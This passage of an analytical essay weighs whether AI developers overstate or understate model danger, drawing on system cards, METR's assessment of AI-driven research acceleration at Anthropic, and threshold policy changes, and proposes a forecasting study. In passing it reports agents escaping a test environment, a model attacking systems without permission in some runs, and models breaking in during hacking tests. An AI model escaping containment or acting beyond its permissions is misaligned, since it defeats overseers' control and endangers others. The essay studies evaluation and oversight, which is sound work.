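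| Contractors agreed exactly with 89% of Mythos Preview's severity ratings (2026) | Technical post | In a larger sample, 62.4% of flaws rated high or critical were so | Over |
| OpenAI's test environment was "highly isolated" (2026) | Incident statement | Agents had escaped; staff had missed earlier signs | Under |
| Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model to date" (2026) | Pre-launch post | Completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for its predecessor | Under |
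| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low (2026) | Risk report | METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence offered for it | About right |
| Opus 5 is weaker at hacking than Mythos 5 (2026) | System card | AI Security Institute found it similar, modestly worse | About right |
| Catastrophic risk from misalignment is very low (July 2026) | System card | Anthropic raised it to "low" after its models' break-ins came to light | Under |
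| AI has not yet doubled Anthropic's pace of development (September 2026) | System card | Outside estimate near the line, with a wide margin | About right |

Three of the eleven claims overstated the danger, three understated it and five were about right. Another reader could rate several of them differently. OpenAI hedged its GPT-2 warning so heavily that the warning could reasonably be rated about right, and the two severity figures for Mythos Preview measure slightly different things. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 was mixed. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research.

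The sample is too small to show whether developers overstate or understate danger more often. Of the six mistaken claims, three overstated danger and three understated it. Even if those six were a random sample, that split would be consistent with overstatements making up anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent of all mistakes. The sample is also not random. Eight of the eleven claims come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and all drew enough attention for somebody to check them. The most dramatic number in the espionage report is excluded because nobody outside Anthropic could test it. The sample includes no claims from Meta, Google, xAI or the Chinese developers, and the developers that publish least may understate danger most.

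### Whether the venue decides the direction

The conflicting evidence would make sense if developers exaggerated danger where they want attention and minimised it where admitting it would cost them money. In that case, announcements and threat reports would tend to overstate danger, while formal decisions about safety thresholds would tend to understate it.

The table gives the venue view some support. All three overstatements appeared in announcements or accompanying posts. But two of the three understatements also came from public statements, OpenAI's account of its test environment and its praise of Astra. Only one of the six mistaken claims appeared in a formal document. It was an understatement, as the venue view predicts, but a random guess would have had an even chance of being right.

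The mistakes divide more cleanly by subject. The three overstatements concern what a model could do in an attacker's hands, and the three understatements concern whether the developer had its model under control. A buyer may pay more for a model that is frighteningly good at hacking, but will hesitate over one that gets out of its test environment. If a claim's subject had no bearing on whether it was overstated or understated, a division this clean would still occur about one time in 20. That isn't strong evidence, because the explanation came from these same cases, and a fair test would need new ones.

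Developers do not always choose the lower risk rating in formal decisions. Anthropic placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule the danger out, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and rated Astra Critical. In each case the developer had safeguards ready and could sell the model almost immediately. Developers seem willing to declare a threshold crossed when they can already meet its requirements, but these cases do not show whether they would do so when they can't.

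### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. In the system card, Anthropic declared one threshold reached and two not reached. It treated the model as having "CB-1" abilities, meaning it could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model fell short of "CB-2", the level at which a model replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of its own research that it could attribute to AI. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

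Anthropic based the CB-2 finding on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had made the same judgement "with some uncertainty". In May 2025, Anthropic had treated uncertainty as sufficient reason to move Opus 4 up a level. Opus 5.5 may have been further from the threshold, but outsiders have no test of new weapons to check this against, and nobody would want a real one to be run.

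The misalignment finding is weaker evidence of understatement than it first appears, because "low" was an increase from "very low", the rating Anthropic had published as recently as 24 July, when it released Opus 5. Anthropic said it raised the rating because it had become less certain after its disclosures, beginning on 30 July, about its models' behaviour in hacking tests. The earliest break-in it disclosed dated from April. If Anthropic had searched its records sooner, it might have published the higher rating in July.

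Outsiders have examined the research finding most closely. Anthropic wrote that external testing was consistent with it. METR tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days but noted that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" (METR, 2026). METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

Six weeks later, on 5 November, METR published a much deeper check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after working from 12 August to 29 October with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. By Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the increase was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5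 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of it to the use of AI.

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, a little under Anthropic's threshold. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. METR's best estimate therefore agrees with Anthropic's finding, but its range extends well above the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

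The measured acceleration depends on the baseline period. Anthropic's February threshold was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, whereas METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may overstate the models' abilities.

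Anthropic's published figures rose with each new estimate. Mowshowitz gives the Opus 5.5 card's estimate as at least 1.5 times, and the card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A system card describes the model on sale, while the company's research may already use a stronger one. This produces unintended understatement, since a card can be accurate about its own model and still be out of date about the company.

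Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy. His reason is plausible, but without the evidence the public must take METR's word for much of the case.

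The venue view, which predicts that announcements will make a model sound more dangerous than technical documents do, fits the Opus 5.5 launch as a whole poorly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) stressed speed, price and good behaviour, including the best scores of any model on the company's alignment audit. The less flattering results were in the system card. When Anthropic tested the model on computer tasks without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. The announcement tended to understate the danger, and the system card was franker. Mythos Preview and GPT-2 had frightening announcements, but their makers were explaining why the public could not have them, whereas customers could buy Opus 5.5 the day it was announced.

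### What happens when a threshold costs less

Anthropic's policy change of 24 February 2026 altered what reaching a threshold requires of the company. The old policy read as a promise to stop training or releasing models if Anthropic could not keep their risks acceptable, and the new one drops that promise. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund point out that the pledge was never fully unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was racing ahead without them. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved the more expensive measures, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

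Suppose, using invented figures, that wrongly reporting a model as below a danger threshold would cost a developer 100 in blame and liability, and that declaring the threshold crossed costs 80 in safeguards and delay. The developer saves money by declaring only if it thinks the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 80 per cent. If declaring costs 10, the developer will declare at any chance above 10 per cent, so the lower cost removes most of its reason to understate the danger.

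It also makes the declaration a weaker signal than a pause would have been, because a developer could then profit from declaring a harmless model dangerous. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a risk report that admits unacceptable danger while defending the release would not alarm the public the way a pause would. On balance, they still preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

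If the old burdens had been the main thing keeping Anthropic from declaring thresholds crossed, it should have done so more readily after February. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, as this reasoning predicts, but it also changed the thresholds. The February rewrite removed the lower of two research thresholds, which was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. That same month, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might come close to doing a junior engineer's whole job with the right tools around it. Three months later, version 3.3 of the policy narrowed the test for new weapons from whether a model could significantly help an attacker to whether it could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that such experts are only one of many obstacles to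 making a new weapon, and that Anthropic's system card had called the change a clarification although the policy itself called it a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both research and new weapons.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change. Its tests had improved, and a threshold that any recent model would cross isn't very informative. But a model that fails the new test may have passed the old one, so a reader who sees "not reached" in two successive cards cannot tell whether the danger stayed the same. Even with cheaper safeguards, Anthropic evidently still had reasons to stay below a threshold. The word "crossed" still worries customers and prompts questions from legislators, and from June to November 2026 it would have coincided with a share sale. Admitting that AI had doubled the speed of its research would also have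 been awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could measure the bias directly if developers had to predict the results of outside tests in advance. Before each release, a developer would file a forecast with a neutral body for a fixed list of tests, covering how often the model will finish a simulated network attack, how much it will improve novices' laboratory work, and how often it will attack a system it has no permission to touch. The developer would give a range for each and state which of its thresholds it considered crossed under its current definitions. Testers whom the developer neither chose nor paid would run the same version of the model, with the same filters on or off, and try hard to elicit its full capabilities. The neutral body would publish the forecast and the results together,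 whatever they showed, and the signed difference between them would be the bias.

To test whether the venue affects how developers present danger, readers who had not seen the test results could read each announcement, system card and threat report and write down the score they expect. If announcements overstate danger, these readers will expect higher scores than the testers found. Comparing tests of skills that customers buy with tests for failures of control would show whether the subject matters more than the venue.

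The number of models needed depends on how lopsided developers' mistakes are. If 70 per cent of the mistakes fall on one side, about 50 mistaken forecasts would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the imbalance. If the split is 60 to 40, they would need nearly 200. Each forecast should be about a different model, because several forecasts about one model are likely to miss in the same direction. Anthropic announced eight models between February and September 2026, and five developers working at that rate would reach 50 within a year.

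Developers would try to game the scoring. One could give ranges too wide to be wrong, so the scoring would have to reward narrow ranges as well as accurate ones. Another could train its model on the tests, so the testers would need to keep some of them secret. Forecasting low on purpose would not help, because the outside result would expose it. Developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse to take part, so a law or a condition of government contracts would work better than an invitation.

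The study would not cover incidents that a developer never mentions, or warnings about systems that do not exist yet. To find unreported incidents, the neutral body could have evaluators sample a company's internal logs at random and count the serious events missing from its public reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that a developer can give outsiders that much access to its records, and why it should agree beforehand not to remove the numbers on which the conclusions depend.
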